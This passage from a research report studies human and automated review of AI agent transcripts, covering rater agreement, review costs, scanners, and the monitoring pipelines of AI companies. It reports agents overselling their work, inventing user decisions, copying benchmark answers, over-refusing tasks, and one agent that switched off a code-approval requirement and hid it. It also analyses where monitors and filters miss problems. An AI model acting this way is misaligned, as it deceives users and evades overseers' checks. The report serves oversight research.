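Kappa can be near zero even when reviewers are not guessing. When Smith and colleagues' raters checked the scorer's findings of false claims, two raters agreed 77% of the time and kappa was 0.01. Suppose all those findings were correct and each rater wrongly rejected a random 13% of them. They would agree 77% of the time and have a kappa of zero, although each was right 87% of the time. But their rejections would not help find the scorer's mistakes.

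### Narrow questions and expert reviewers

The best evidence that agreement depends on the question asked comes from Adeniji and colleagues. The same two people answered different questions about 60 moments when a calculator had given an agent a wrong value. They agreed on which value the agent used next in 32 of the 35 cases that both could decide, but agreed in only 24 of 42 cases (a kappa of 0.17) on whether the agent had replaced the wrong value without saying so.

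A reviewer can answer the first question by finding a number in the transcript, but the second also requires deciding what counts as quiet. An agent might write "verify" without admitting an error, or calculate the same quantity in a different way. Smith and colleagues' raters also agreed more on the more concrete questions. Kappa was 0.39 for whether the agent had made a threat, but 0.17 for whether it had argued beyond neutral presentation.

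Reviewers of the flight-booking agent would probably agree on whether it called the refund tool before checking the fare rules. They would agree less often on whether it gave in too easily to an angry passenger. Rapid reviewers have to answer an even broader question, whether anything looks wrong. None of these studies measured agreement on that question, but agreement would probably be lower than on the specific questions they tested.

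Agreement among Tang and colleagues' specialists dropped only slightly on borderline cases, perhaps because the written rule settled many of them. But with only 40 such cases, the 95% interval for kappa runs from 0.57 to 0.91, so the true drop could be much larger. Jia and colleagues, whose reviewers had to judge a whole run, attribute the remaining disagreement to borderline runs.

The effect of expertise is harder to isolate. The specialists agreed far more often than the paid non-experts, but they also answered a narrower question about a shorter passage. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) suggests that expertise alone doesn't guarantee agreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses on eight factors, using shared instructions and a calibrated scoring guide. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (roughly the share of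 the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses), ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually want at least 0.40.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could do the most damage. They agreed most about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although its guidelines are less prescriptive. The study suggests that the psychiatrists tolerated different levels of clinical risk and differed over how directive an AI model should be. Correlations can also be low when all the responses are of similar quality, because raters then have little real difference to detect. That could explain part of the result, but not why some psychiatrists consistently gave higher scores than others.

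OpenAI had similar difficulty on a larger scale. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. According to The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, experts who rated the model's responses agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If each expert approved half the responses, kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. If each approved 80%, it would be 0.09 to 0.28.

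### What a second reading costs

Jia and colleagues paid four students US$35 an hour for two hours of work each. The students did 320 readings in total, so they spent an average of at most 90 seconds on each, almost exactly the rapid reviewer's pace in the booking example. Two independent readings of a run cost US$1.75. The 80.0% agreement is one of the few measurements made at the speed of rapid review, although the runs were short and the students had a summary of the safety boundary to apply.

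Smith and colleagues' raters spent 10 to 40 minutes on each transcript. They received £3, £5 or £8 per transcript, depending on its length, plus a bonus if needed to reach £12.71 an hour. Despite taking longer, they agreed with each other no more than the students did, but the transcripts and questions were different, so the comparison can't show whether slower reading improves agreement.

Reading each of the 300 booking transcripts twice would take 15 hours at the students' pace, or 100 to 400 hours at the pace of Smith and colleagues' raters. The slower pace would cost about £1,270 to £5,080 at £12.71 an hour. Neither estimate includes writing a codebook or settling disagreements. Reviewers with the expertise to trace an agent's mistakes would also expect higher pay.

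A team can save money by having a second person read only some of the transcripts, as Smith and colleagues did. But a random tenth of the 300 booking transcripts would contain, on average, only 0.6 cases of a problem that occurs in one transcript in 50. The reviewers would probably agree on nearly everything, and the team would learn almost nothing about how reliably they spot that problem. Adding transcripts that the first reviewer or a scanner flagged would give the second reviewer more to find. The resulting kappa would apply only to that mixture, so the team would also need to report the counts behind it.

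### Reviewers who can see the machine's label

Many teams ask people to check labels that a program or AI model has already assigned. This is faster than labeling from scratch, but reviewers may accept the machine's label without reading the transcript closely.

In the study by Adeniji and colleagues, one of the researchers reviewed 90 transcripts with the automatic labels on screen. For 67 of them, the reviewer confirmed all the labels in one step instead of answering each question separately. Adeniji and colleagues acknowledge that this favors agreement. They later gave other transcripts to the two annotators who could not see the labels:

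| Question | Reviewer who saw the automatic labels agreed with them | Annotators who did not see the labels agreed with them |
|---|---|---|
| Was the final answer correct? | 67 of 67 | 40 of 40 and 40 of 40 |
| Did the agent recover from the wrong value? | 19 of 19 | 17 of 20 and 17 of 18 |
| Did the wrong value matter to the answer? | 18 of 18 | 18 of 21 and 21 of 21 |
| Did the agent verify the result? | 67 of 81 | 31 of 40 and 27 of 40 |

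Agreement was usually lower when the annotators could not see the labels, though other differences may have contributed. The first reviewer chose which transcripts to read, while the annotators had a random sample. The team also revised the rule for detecting recovery after the first round of review, then retested it on the same transcripts. The annotators matched every label on whether the final answer was correct, so the one-step confirmations of those labels had probably hidden no errors.

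Reviewers sometimes reject the labels they are shown. When Tang and colleagues built their test set, reviewers checked cases with the initial label visible, and their 477 recorded judgements on candidate cases include 59 rejections and 34 skips. But such records can't show how many wrong labels the reviewers accepted, because that requires a comparison with people who labeled the same cases without seeing the initial label.

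The risk is high when rapid review starts from a scanner's flags. Suppose the scanner marks a booking transcript as a forbidden refund, and the reviewer has 96 seconds to confirm it. The quickest way to finish is to find the refund call and click "yes" without reading the fare rules. The team could have reviewers record their own answer before they see the label. It would also have to mix in unflagged transcripts, because reviewers who receive only flagged ones already know what the scanner decided.

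### Reviewers who apply their own rule

A reviewer may not follow the codebook even when the label is hidden. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested whether coding agents do more than the user asks. They had an AI model continue real coding sessions in the user's role. In one test, the simulated user asked only questions, such as why some code was slow, and an AI judge checked whether the agent edited files anyway.

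One person reviewed 30 transcripts, ten from each of three tests, without being able to see the judge's verdicts. On the questions-only test, the reviewer agreed with the judge on seven of ten transcripts, with a kappa of 0.44. In the other three, the agent had changed only comments or text documents, and the reviewer did not count these edits because they left the program's behaviour unchanged. But the written rule covered any file that the agent edited, created or deleted while answering. On the other two tests, the reviewer felt able to decide 18 of the 20 transcripts and agreed with the judge on all 18.

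Lim and Neo treat this as the reviewer's error and keep the strict rule. The judge flagged about 52 of the 300 transcripts in this test, or 17%. After weighting the sample to represent all 300, Lim and Neo estimate that the reviewer would have accepted 55% of those flags, which would cut the rate to just under 10%. This is a rough estimate from ten transcripts, but it shows that an unwritten exception for harmless edits could change a published rate substantially.

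Smith and colleagues interpret similar disagreements differently. They read 48 cases in which raters had disagreed with the AI scorer, prioritizing those where both raters had. The scorer was clearly wrong in 12, and they attribute almost all of the other 36 to ambiguous scoring rules. For instance, raters had to judge whether an agent had offered to change its proposal at any point. They consistently stopped counting offers once the other agent had rejected the proposal, apparently because they saw later concessions as a separate matter.

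These raters had independently arrived at the same unwritten rule. Raters who do this will agree with each other, so a high kappa can't show that they followed the codebook. In other cases, the raters followed the written rules more closely than the scorer did. When labeling persuasion techniques, raters tended to follow the definitions, while the scorer tended to follow its examples, which were broader.

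Lim and Neo asked their reviewer to give a reason for each label, which makes it easier to spot when a reviewer is applying a rule that isn't in the codebook. A team reviewing the booking agent could do the same. If one reviewer keeps passing forbidden refunds with the note "only a few pounds", the team can add a minimum amount to the codebook or tell the reviewer to count every forbidden refund, however small.

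### Disagreement as error or as information

Researchers disagree about what to do when reviewers still differ after such corrections. Some treat the reviewers' differences as measurement error and resolve them. Tang and colleagues sent uncertain cases to a third expert, and Lim and Neo overruled their reviewer. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) makes a strong case for this approach because clinicians often differ on its subject. It uses clinicians' consensus as the standard for judging how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. With a structured scoring guide, the main AI judge reached a reliability of 0.71 to 0.79 against clinicians, on a scale that corrects for chance as kappa does.

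Comparing models requires a fixed standard, because otherwise a difference between two agents may only reflect who read their transcripts. An imperfect standard is enough for this purpose if all reviewers apply it in the same way.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, by contrast, found that psychiatrists' disagreements ran in one direction 3.5 times as often as in the other, and that the gap between raters reached 1.69 points on a five-point scale. The study links these differences to the psychiatrists' clinical frameworks and argues that neither averaging their scores nor adding more raters would resolve them. If one psychiatrist gives a very directive response five points and another gives it two, the average represents neither view.

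A consistent difference between raters may mean only that one is stricter, not that they disagree on principle. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how opinion divides across the profession. A consensus score can be reliable even when the clinicians behind it initially disagreed widely, so the success of the consensus approach does not refute the study. Adjudication in *Conduct Under Pressure* similarly raised agreement largely by applying one person's rulings.

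How to handle a disagreement between reviewers depends on whether it is about what happened or about what is acceptable. If two reviewers differ on whether the booking agent checked the fare rules, one of them has misread the transcript, and a third reader can settle it. If they differ on whether the agent should have told a distressed passenger to call a crisis line instead of continuing with the booking, rereading may not help. The team may still have to choose one answer to count cases, but it can publish the split alongside the count.

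## What systematic analysis of AI transcripts finds beyond a quick reading

A team with thousands of transcripts can't have two people read each one, so systematic studies usually divide the work. People decide what to look for and check the results, while an automated scanner processes the full set. Four projects from 2025 and 2026, three using transcripts from tests and one using real coding sessions, show what this approach can find.

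### From a hand-read sample to a full scan

In the most detailed guide to systematic transcript analysis, Dubois and colleagues divide the work into seven steps and follow one example through them. The guide is built around Inspect Scout, a free tool for running scanners over large sets of transcripts, which the UK AI Security Institute developed with Meridian Labs.

The researchers had run agents on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. First, they defined their purpose, which was to check whether anything had made the results invalid. Second, they put the completed runs in a searchable database. Third, they read some low-scoring transcripts by hand and saw agents decline key steps as too dangerous or stop halfway. This gave them a more specific question for the fourth step, which was how often agents refused.

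In the fifth step, the team wrote a scanner that gave an AI model their four-category codebook, because a keyword search had missed many refusals. The model read whole transcripts, since an agent can refuse at first and comply later. In trials on 10 and then 20 transcripts, the scanner sometimes continued the security puzzle instead of grading the transcript, so the team rewrote its instructions.

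In the sixth step, a researcher labeled 400 transcripts by hand to test the scanner, which chose the same category as the researcher, out of four, 99.0% of the time. The paper names both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 as the scanning model, so it is unclear which achieved this. The check also showed that some agents abandoned a puzzle after claiming it was unsolvable. The team added this behavior to the definition of indirect refusal and ran the scanner again. In the last step, the team used the results to count each model's refusals.

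The third step needs human reading, because nobody would have written a refusal scanner without first noticing refusals. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* advises teams to read at least a few transcripts themselves. Systematic analysis therefore starts with something much like rapid review, and teams may never write a scanner for a problem that the first readers overlook.

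People are the bottleneck in the sixth step. The experts who traced agent failures for Zhang and colleagues took 27 minutes per transcript. At that pace, labeling 400 transcripts would take 180 hours. Refusals are quicker to spot, but Dubois and colleagues recommend several raters for subjective categories such as harmfulness. They also recommend repeating the validation whenever a team changes the scanning model. If the scanner reports only the problems it finds, people also have to read some of the transcripts it did not flag.

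### Refusals in 6,390 test transcripts

*Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an early systematic analysis of transcripts. Nine models made ten attempts at each of 71 private security puzzles, producing 6,390 transcripts. Many were longer than 10,000 words. If they averaged 10,000 words, one person would need about 4,260 hours, or more than two working years, to read them all once.

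The team began by reading a sample of failed attempts at ten of the puzzles. They saw that one model, B4, submitted refusals instead of answers. Another, B5, also refused or set off its developer's policy warnings. Three other models gave up after a first attempt and either claimed the task was impossible or asked the user for help.

Counts over the full set then showed how much the refusals had distorted the results. About 30% of B4's transcripts ran to around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of the same refusal. B4 used the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its score therefore couldn't show whether it could solve the puzzles it had refused. A standard refusal phrase appeared in 10% of B5's transcripts, and a policy warning appeared in 31%.

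A quick human review would probably have found the main faults, since the team first noticed them in a small sample. In B4, 30% of transcripts consisted mostly of refusals, so a reviewer who opened ten at random would have had a 97% chance of seeing at least one, and would have been unlikely to miss the problem. Ten of B5's transcripts would have had a 65% chance of including its refusal phrase. But ten transcripts are too few to show how common a fault is, since finding refusals in three of them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

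The first readers had described a model called A1 as giving up without refusing outright, but a scan found outright refusals on several puzzles. The Institute had only spot-checked the scanners, so this finding is less certain than the counts for B4.

The scans were cheap. GPT-4.1 checked every message in 90 transcripts for ten statements for about £300. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts for one statement would cost about £2,100, and probably less, because the 90 were long, failed attempts. But the team searched mainly for what its readers had already noticed. The Institute acknowledges that the hand-reading had no fixed protocol, so a different reader might have chosen different faults to scan for.

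### Faults that readers need background knowledge to recognise

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, searched its test transcripts for agents that cheated. CAISI had evaluated too many models on too many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for people to read every transcript, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025).

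CAISI had three AI models grade each transcript for cheating. It gave them examples of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, a general "other" category and information about the intended solution. Each model had to justify any suspicion, cite the relevant messages and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. In its reported results, CAISI counted a case if the average confidence was at least 5. If a model that saw no cheating counted as zero, one fully certain model could not trigger a detection alone, because the average would be only 3.3. This would reduce false alarms but also exclude subtle cheating that only one model recognised.

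CAISI's description includes no accuracy figures and no comparison with human readers. A quick reader who lacked the information CAISI gave its AI graders would be at a disadvantage. For example, a reader who doesn't know the published solution to a task could mistake an agent that copied it for one that solved the task.

Mohl and colleagues measured accuracy in their July 2026 study of flawed benchmarks. They wrote scanners for four kinds of flaw: the agent could access the answer, the agent could guess it, the agent's tools did not work, or the instructions left the answer's format unclear. Two AI models ran each scanner, and people then graded a sample of the transcripts.

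The results are reported as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the scanner flags, so it is the scanner's detection rate. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

A scanner with no misses and no false alarms scores 1, and a low value on either measure pulls the score down.

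| Flaw | Scanning model | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could guess the answer | GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Agent could get hold of the answer | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Answer format was unclear | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
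| Tools did not work | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Two scanners with the same F1 can be useful for different purposes. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 both had an F1 of 0.50 at detecting access to the answer, but GPT-5.4 found 70% of the cases and Sonnet 4.6 found 42%. GPT-5.4 also raised more false alarms, about three for every two correct flags. It is still the better choice for discovery, because people can discard the false alarms. Even its tool-failure scanner, with an F1 of 0.27, found about three-quarters of the cases, although people would check six flags for each real one. That estimate is rough because the graders confirmed only ten cases.

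The scanners often failed because they lacked background knowledge. In CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, some software is missing on purpose and the agent is supposed to install it. As a scanner, GPT-5.4 often reported the missing software as a broken tool. A hurried human reader who didn't know the benchmark might make the same mistake.

Some of the flaws were common enough to appear in a small sample. Several CORE-Bench tasks told the agent to run an analysis and read a label from the resulting chart. The label was also in the code that drew the chart, so an agent could skip the analysis. In every transcript they read from the easy version of CORE-Bench, the graders found at least potential evidence that the agent had access to the answer. A quick reader would have had an example in the first transcript, but would have needed to realise that the agent was not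 supposed to take the answer from the code.

Other flaws appeared only once or deep inside a transcript. In one of 85 transcripts from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer use, the agent tried to pass by always giving the same single digit, which would have been right about one time in ten. Both scanners flagged it. A reader who opened 20 of the 85 transcripts at random would have had a 24% chance of seeing it. In SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair software, one agent found the official fix in the project's history and copied it, including the explanatory comment. The agent opened that fix at message 69, so someone who read only the start and end of the transcript could easily have mistaken it for the agent's own work.

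Mohl and colleagues say their reviewers would have found some of these issues difficult or impossible to identify unaided, but they didn't test this by giving the same transcripts to readers without scanners.

Some test flaws do not appear in transcripts. When Mohl and colleagues planted solutions in the test environment, agents often attempted the task without using them, and sometimes failed. The transcripts of these attempts rarely showed clearly that a solution had been available. Inspecting the test itself would reveal such a flaw, but reading more transcripts might not.

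### Severe problems in 8,600 real coding sessions

Test transcripts can't show how often problems occur in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the AI research organisation Transluce, analyses about 8,600 real sessions between people and coding agents. Around 5,000 came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's staff.

Transluce looked for two behaviours. Overselling means telling the user that work is more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. Monitor evasion means weakening or skipping a check on the agent's own work without permission. Either counted as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, for example if unreviewed code went into use.

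In one severe case of monitor evasion, a project required another person to approve any change before the agent could add it to the main code. The agent told the user that the automated checks had passed and it was adding the change. It then switched off the approval requirement, added the change and switched the requirement back on. In a severe case of overselling, an agent asked the user sixteen questions through a faulty tool that returned only blank answers. The agent made up a choice each time and recorded it as the user's decision.

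The researchers chose the two behaviours after reading sessions themselves. They used one AI model to help write the scoring rules, tried the rules on 100 random sessions and checked the cases marked severe. While refining the rules, they had a second model argue against each severe verdict. A third model, Claude Opus 5, was the judge.

| Behaviour | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce, all cases | Transluce, severe |
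|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Transluce's headline figure of around 2% for each severe behaviour applies only to the SWE-chat sessions. Across both sources, the rate for each behaviour was about 1.1%.

A quick reader of SWE-chat would almost certainly have found overselling in some form. With a detection rate of 0.6, ten random sessions would give a 90% chance of at least one find. Severe cases are harder to find. The table applies the detection formula, 1 − (1 − pd)^n, to a behaviour with a prevalence of 2%:

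| Reader's detection rate | Chance of a find in 60 sessions | Chance of a find in 300 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | over 99% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 45% |

The detection rate probably varies a lot between cases. In the session with the invented decisions, the user next asked where the answers had come from, so even a fast reader might have noticed. The agent that switched off the approval rule never told the user, and the evidence was in a tool call, so a person who read only the conversation would have missed it. Transluce reports that lies by omission are especially hard to catch, because the judge has to check the whole transcript for something that did not happen.

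The sample also has to be random. One user accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because their projects had explicit review rules for agents to break. Without that user's cases, the rate would fall to about 1.1%. If a reviewer read only a few users' sessions, the chance of finding a case would depend heavily on whether that user was included. A team that reads only its own sessions could also get a false impression of how agents behave elsewhere. At Transluce's rate of 0.1% for severe overselling, even a reviewer who never missed a case would have only a 26% chance of finding one in 300 sessions.

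Transluce's figures may be too low, because its researchers focused on avoiding false alarms. They told the judge to call a case severe only on strong evidence and to treat unknowns as not severe. They compared the judge's verdicts with a small set of human labels, but they give no estimate of how many severe cases it missed.

### When human labels are the answer key

The accuracy figures for the refusal and benchmark scanners treat human labels as correct. This is circular if a scanner is meant to find problems that people miss.

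Suppose 50 of 1,000 booking transcripts contain a forbidden refund. One person reads them all and finds 30. A scanner flags 40 of the 50 and nothing else. Of its 40 flags, 24 match the person's and 16 are real cases the person missed. If the person's labels are the answer key, those 16 count as false alarms. The scanner's precision appears to be 0.60 when it is really 1, and its F1 appears to be 0.69 when it is really 0.89. Both missed the remaining four refunds, so the test counts those transcripts as correctly passed.

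The error can also make a scanner look better than it is. If the scanner had flagged the same 30 transcripts as the person, its F1 would have been 1, even though it had missed 20 refunds. A high score may therefore mean only that the scanner misses the same cases as the people who tested it. This matters less for Dubois and colleagues' refusal scanner, because refusals are usually easy to see. The same score would be much less convincing for a scanner that looks for false claims of success.

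Mohl and colleagues suggest that scanners might outperform people at some of this work. In the final test, the graders could see the scanners' reports, which may have helped them notice violations but may also have made them too ready to agree with the scanners.

Graders of an earlier set of transcripts did not see the scanners' output, and the F1 scores were similar, from 0.13 to 0.78. But the team had used that set to improve the scanners, which would tend to raise the scores, so the comparison can't show how much seeing the output affected the graders.

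Reviewers who check only a machine's findings can miss everything it left out, as happened in a study outside AI safety, *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent searched databases and the web for evidence of what ten medical researchers had achieved, then drafted short summaries of the benefits. Two staff members independently reviewed its 507 findings and could accept, edit or reject each one, or add something the agent had missed. Ninety-three findings were rejected by at least one of them, but neither added any.

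The reviewers spent a median of 14 minutes per researcher, or roughly 19 seconds per finding, and they were supposed to open the source for each one. Arvan and colleagues designed the agent to propose too much so that reviewers would mainly delete things. They acknowledge that the review covers only what the agent proposed, not what it missed.

A separate test suggests that the agent did miss some profiles. People and the agent searched for web profiles of the same ten researchers, and Arvan and colleagues pooled the confirmed results. The agent found 82% of the profiles for five researchers and 76% for the other five, missing about 17 of 79 in total. If the lists the staff reviewed had similar gaps, neither reviewer filled any of them. The true number missed in the test may be higher than 17, because the pool excluded any profile that every search missed.

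The same could happen to a safety reviewer who spends the day checking a scanner's flags. They would remove false alarms and produce a reliable list of problems, but learn nothing about the transcripts the scanner didn't flag.

A team can avoid the circularity by using evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the transcript. For the booking agent, the team could compare every claimed booking with the airline's database. It could also plant flaws and count how many the scanner finds. Mohl and colleagues used planted flaws to develop their scanners but left those flaws out of the final scores.

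### The missing direct comparison

No published study appears to have given the same AI transcripts, from tests or real use, to both rapid reviewers and full coders. The UK AI Security Institute's readers took a small sample, but nobody coded that sample in full. Mohl and colleagues' five graders could consult benchmark documents, search the web and use AI assistance, so their work was closer to careful coding than to rapid review. Transluce relied on an AI judge for the full set.

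Researchers could compare quick reading with systematic analysis using SWE-chat, which is public, or the transcripts that Mohl and colleagues have released. One group of readers would have 96 seconds or eight minutes per transcript, and another group would code the same transcripts in full.

The main obstacle is getting enough transcripts that contain problems. If 2% of transcripts have one, a random sample would need about 5,000 transcripts to include the 100 affected ones that Mohl and colleagues aimed for. Reading each transcript carefully once, at 27 minutes each, would take 2,250 hours.

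Researchers could save most of that time by starting with the roughly 95 SWE-chat sessions that Transluce's judge marked as severe monitor evasion and adding a few hundred others. The full coders would first have to check the judge's verdicts. They would also have to code the other sessions completely, because the answer key would otherwise omit any severe case the judge missed.

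## How much human review AI companies do, and what they report about its accuracy

Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models as agents on too large a scale for people to read most of the transcripts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. It also reports that both companies leave most review to other AI models and that people read only a tiny share of the transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that tests models and the systems that monitor them.

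Most of the available figures describe agents that work inside the companies, not conversations with customers. For customers, Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 lists other safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and threat intelligence. Those safeguards are meant to detect people trying to misuse a model, whereas internal monitoring is meant to detect misconduct by the agent itself, so a rate of human review for internal agents can't be applied to customer traffic.

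### From a flag to a human reader

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research institute GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), describes the usual arrangement. An AI model called a monitor reads the transcript of an agent's actions and flags anything suspicious. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and, if it is, decide what to do. This is called offline monitoring because it takes place after the agent has acted. As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published information about their offline monitoring.

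The companies are mainly worried about sabotage. Anthropic's February report gives the example of a model that alters the results of AI safety research, either by mistake or because it is pursuing dangerous goals. This would be harder to recognise than a forbidden refund, because the reviewer would need to understand the research as well as the transcript.

Anthropic has a further automated stage between the monitor and the reviewer. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post about the company's later report, this stage filters out false positives and leaves about 50 transcripts a week for researchers who specialise in AI control, the study of how to keep models safe even if they have harmful goals. Pistillo and colleagues add that an AI model summarises the material before people review it.

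The stated reason for filtering flags is to remove false positives, and the number of flags also makes some filtering unavoidable. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Reading them all would take 67 people working full time at 96 seconds per transcript, the pace of the rapid reviewer in the booking example. It would take 1,125 people at 27 minutes per transcript, the pace of the experts who traced agent failures for Zhang and colleagues.

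Pistillo and colleagues emphasise another motive, that waiting for people slows down AI research. They cite Anthropic's estimate that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. This delay is a reason to let agents act without approval, but it hardly applies to offline monitoring, which happens after the agent has acted. The argument for filtering offline flags is that it saves reviewers' time.

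### One transcript in a million

Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts its internal agents produce. Pistillo and colleagues work it out from two of the company's documents. The August 2026 Risk Report gives the number of transcripts that people review each week, and a later report on the pace of AI development says that the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand. Dividing the 100,000 weekly flags by each rate gives the range:

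| | If monitors flag 2 in 1,000 | If monitors flag 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts flagged per week | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Total transcripts per week | 50 million | 100 million |
| Transcripts people review per week | 50 | 50 |
| Share of flags that people review | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Share of all transcripts that people review | 0.0001% | 0.00005% |

People therefore review one transcript in one or two million, and one flag in 2,000. The calculation uses rounded figures and covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, but even if it is off by a factor of ten, people review at most one transcript in 100,000.

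The total also suggests that many of the transcripts are short. If 30,000 agents working around the clock produced all of them, the average transcript would cover only three to six minutes of work. This holds only if the transcript total and the agent count cover the same set of agents, which is uncertain.

Pistillo and colleagues conclude from OpenAI's March 2026 account of its monitoring that the company escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding transcripts for review, or 100 to 1,000 in every ten million. That is 10 to 200 times Anthropic's share, but it doesn't show that OpenAI is more thorough, because OpenAI's figure counts coding-agent transcripts escalated for review, while Anthropic's counts transcripts from one platform that people reviewed.

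Pistillo and colleagues summarise the two companies' figures by saying that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. Later in the report, they say more precisely that less than 0.01% reaches "dedicated human safety review". The percentages don't count informal review by employees who use agents for their own work, such as an engineer who notices that an agent has skipped a test. Anthropic's February report lists this informal monitoring separately from its automated monitoring.

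### What 50 readings a week can find

The share of problems that reviewers find depends on how well the monitor and filter work, not just on the share of transcripts reviewed. Reading 50 transcripts could be enough if both worked perfectly, but even 5,000 might not be if they worked badly.

Suppose that agents do something seriously wrong in one transcript in a million. At 100 million transcripts a week, there would be 100 cases. If people read 50 transcripts a week chosen at random, they would come across a case about once every 20,000 weeks. If a monitor flagged 100,000 transcripts a week, including 90 of the 100 cases, and people read 50 of those at random, they would come across a case about once every 22 weeks. If a second filter then narrowed the flagged transcripts to 50 and kept half of the 90 cases, 45 of the 50 would be real cases.

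The number of cases that reach a person therefore depends mostly on the second filter, which has to discard 1,999 of every 2,000 flags. If it discarded the wrong ones, the reviewers would be just as busy and could not detect the mistake from their own 50 transcripts.

At this volume, the reviewers don't need to hurry. Fifty transcripts at 27 minutes each would take one person 22.5 hours. Anthropic could also have two people label every transcript independently, which would give it a weekly measure of agreement. At a total of 70 minutes per transcript, as assumed earlier, this would take 58 hours a week, or about one and a half full-time jobs. Long transcripts would take more time, but the cost would still be small compared with that of running 30,000 agents.

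Reviewers who start from an AI summary can't notice what it leaves out if they read nothing else, a problem also found in rapid qualitative analysis. The summary may also influence their judgement. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents advised people on research decisions. Each agent was secretly assigned to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. They would have chosen some of those options anyway, and choosing between research options differs from judging a flag, so the trial shows at most that the risk is worth testing.

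### The monitor that flagged everything employees reported

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that outsiders can learn little from this result if employees catch only obvious cases.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the transcripts contain 100 problems, of which 20 are obvious and 80 are subtle:

| | Problems present | Employees reported | Monitor flagged |
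|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Subtle | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 40 |

The monitor flagged all ten problems that employees reported, as OpenAI's did, but it missed 60 of the 100 problems. Comparing the monitor's flags with employees' reports tests it only on problems that people noticed.

It also doesn't show how much people miss. To show that, OpenAI would need to publish the reverse figure, the share of the monitor's confirmed finds that employees also reported, which is 10 of 40, or 25%, in the example. Even that would overstate the share of all problems that employees reported, which was only 10%, because the monitor and the employees both tended to miss the subtle ones. The two-reviewer estimate would put the total at 40, implying that the monitor and the employees together missed nothing.

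A low reverse figure would also need careful interpretation, because employees may never have opened the transcript, may have read it without noticing the problem, or may have noticed it and not reported it. Since their job was to use the agent rather than review it, the figure would show how often ordinary use leads to problems being reported, but not how well OpenAI's safety reviewers judge the transcripts they receive.

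The strength of OpenAI's claim also depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported ten transcripts and the monitor had flagged them all, it could still miss up to 26% of such cases, at 95% confidence. With 100 reports, all flagged, that limit would fall to about 3%. Both limits would apply only to the kinds of problem that employees notice.

The comparison is still useful because employees' reports come from real work, so nobody has to guess what a realistic problem would look like. A monitor that missed several of the reported problems would clearly be inadequate. OpenAI's result rules out that failure, but it can't show that the monitor catches problems people overlook.

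### The missing stages in the companies' tests

Both companies also test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts made to contain harmful actions that a misaligned model might take. They count how many of these the monitors flag. The testers already know that the transcripts contain harmful actions, so the test doesn't rely on employees to notice problems.

GovAI's criticism is that Anthropic's published results stop too early. The company reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those transcripts get through the later filters to a human reviewer. A high rate at the first stage can therefore coexist with a low rate for the whole process. Suppose a company plants 200 synthetic attacks across all its agents' work:

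| Stage | Assumed success rate | Attacks remaining |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor covers this kind of work | 90% | 180 |
| The monitor flags the transcript | 80% | 144 |
| The filter sends it to a person | 50% | 72 |
| The person recognises the problem | 75% | 54 |

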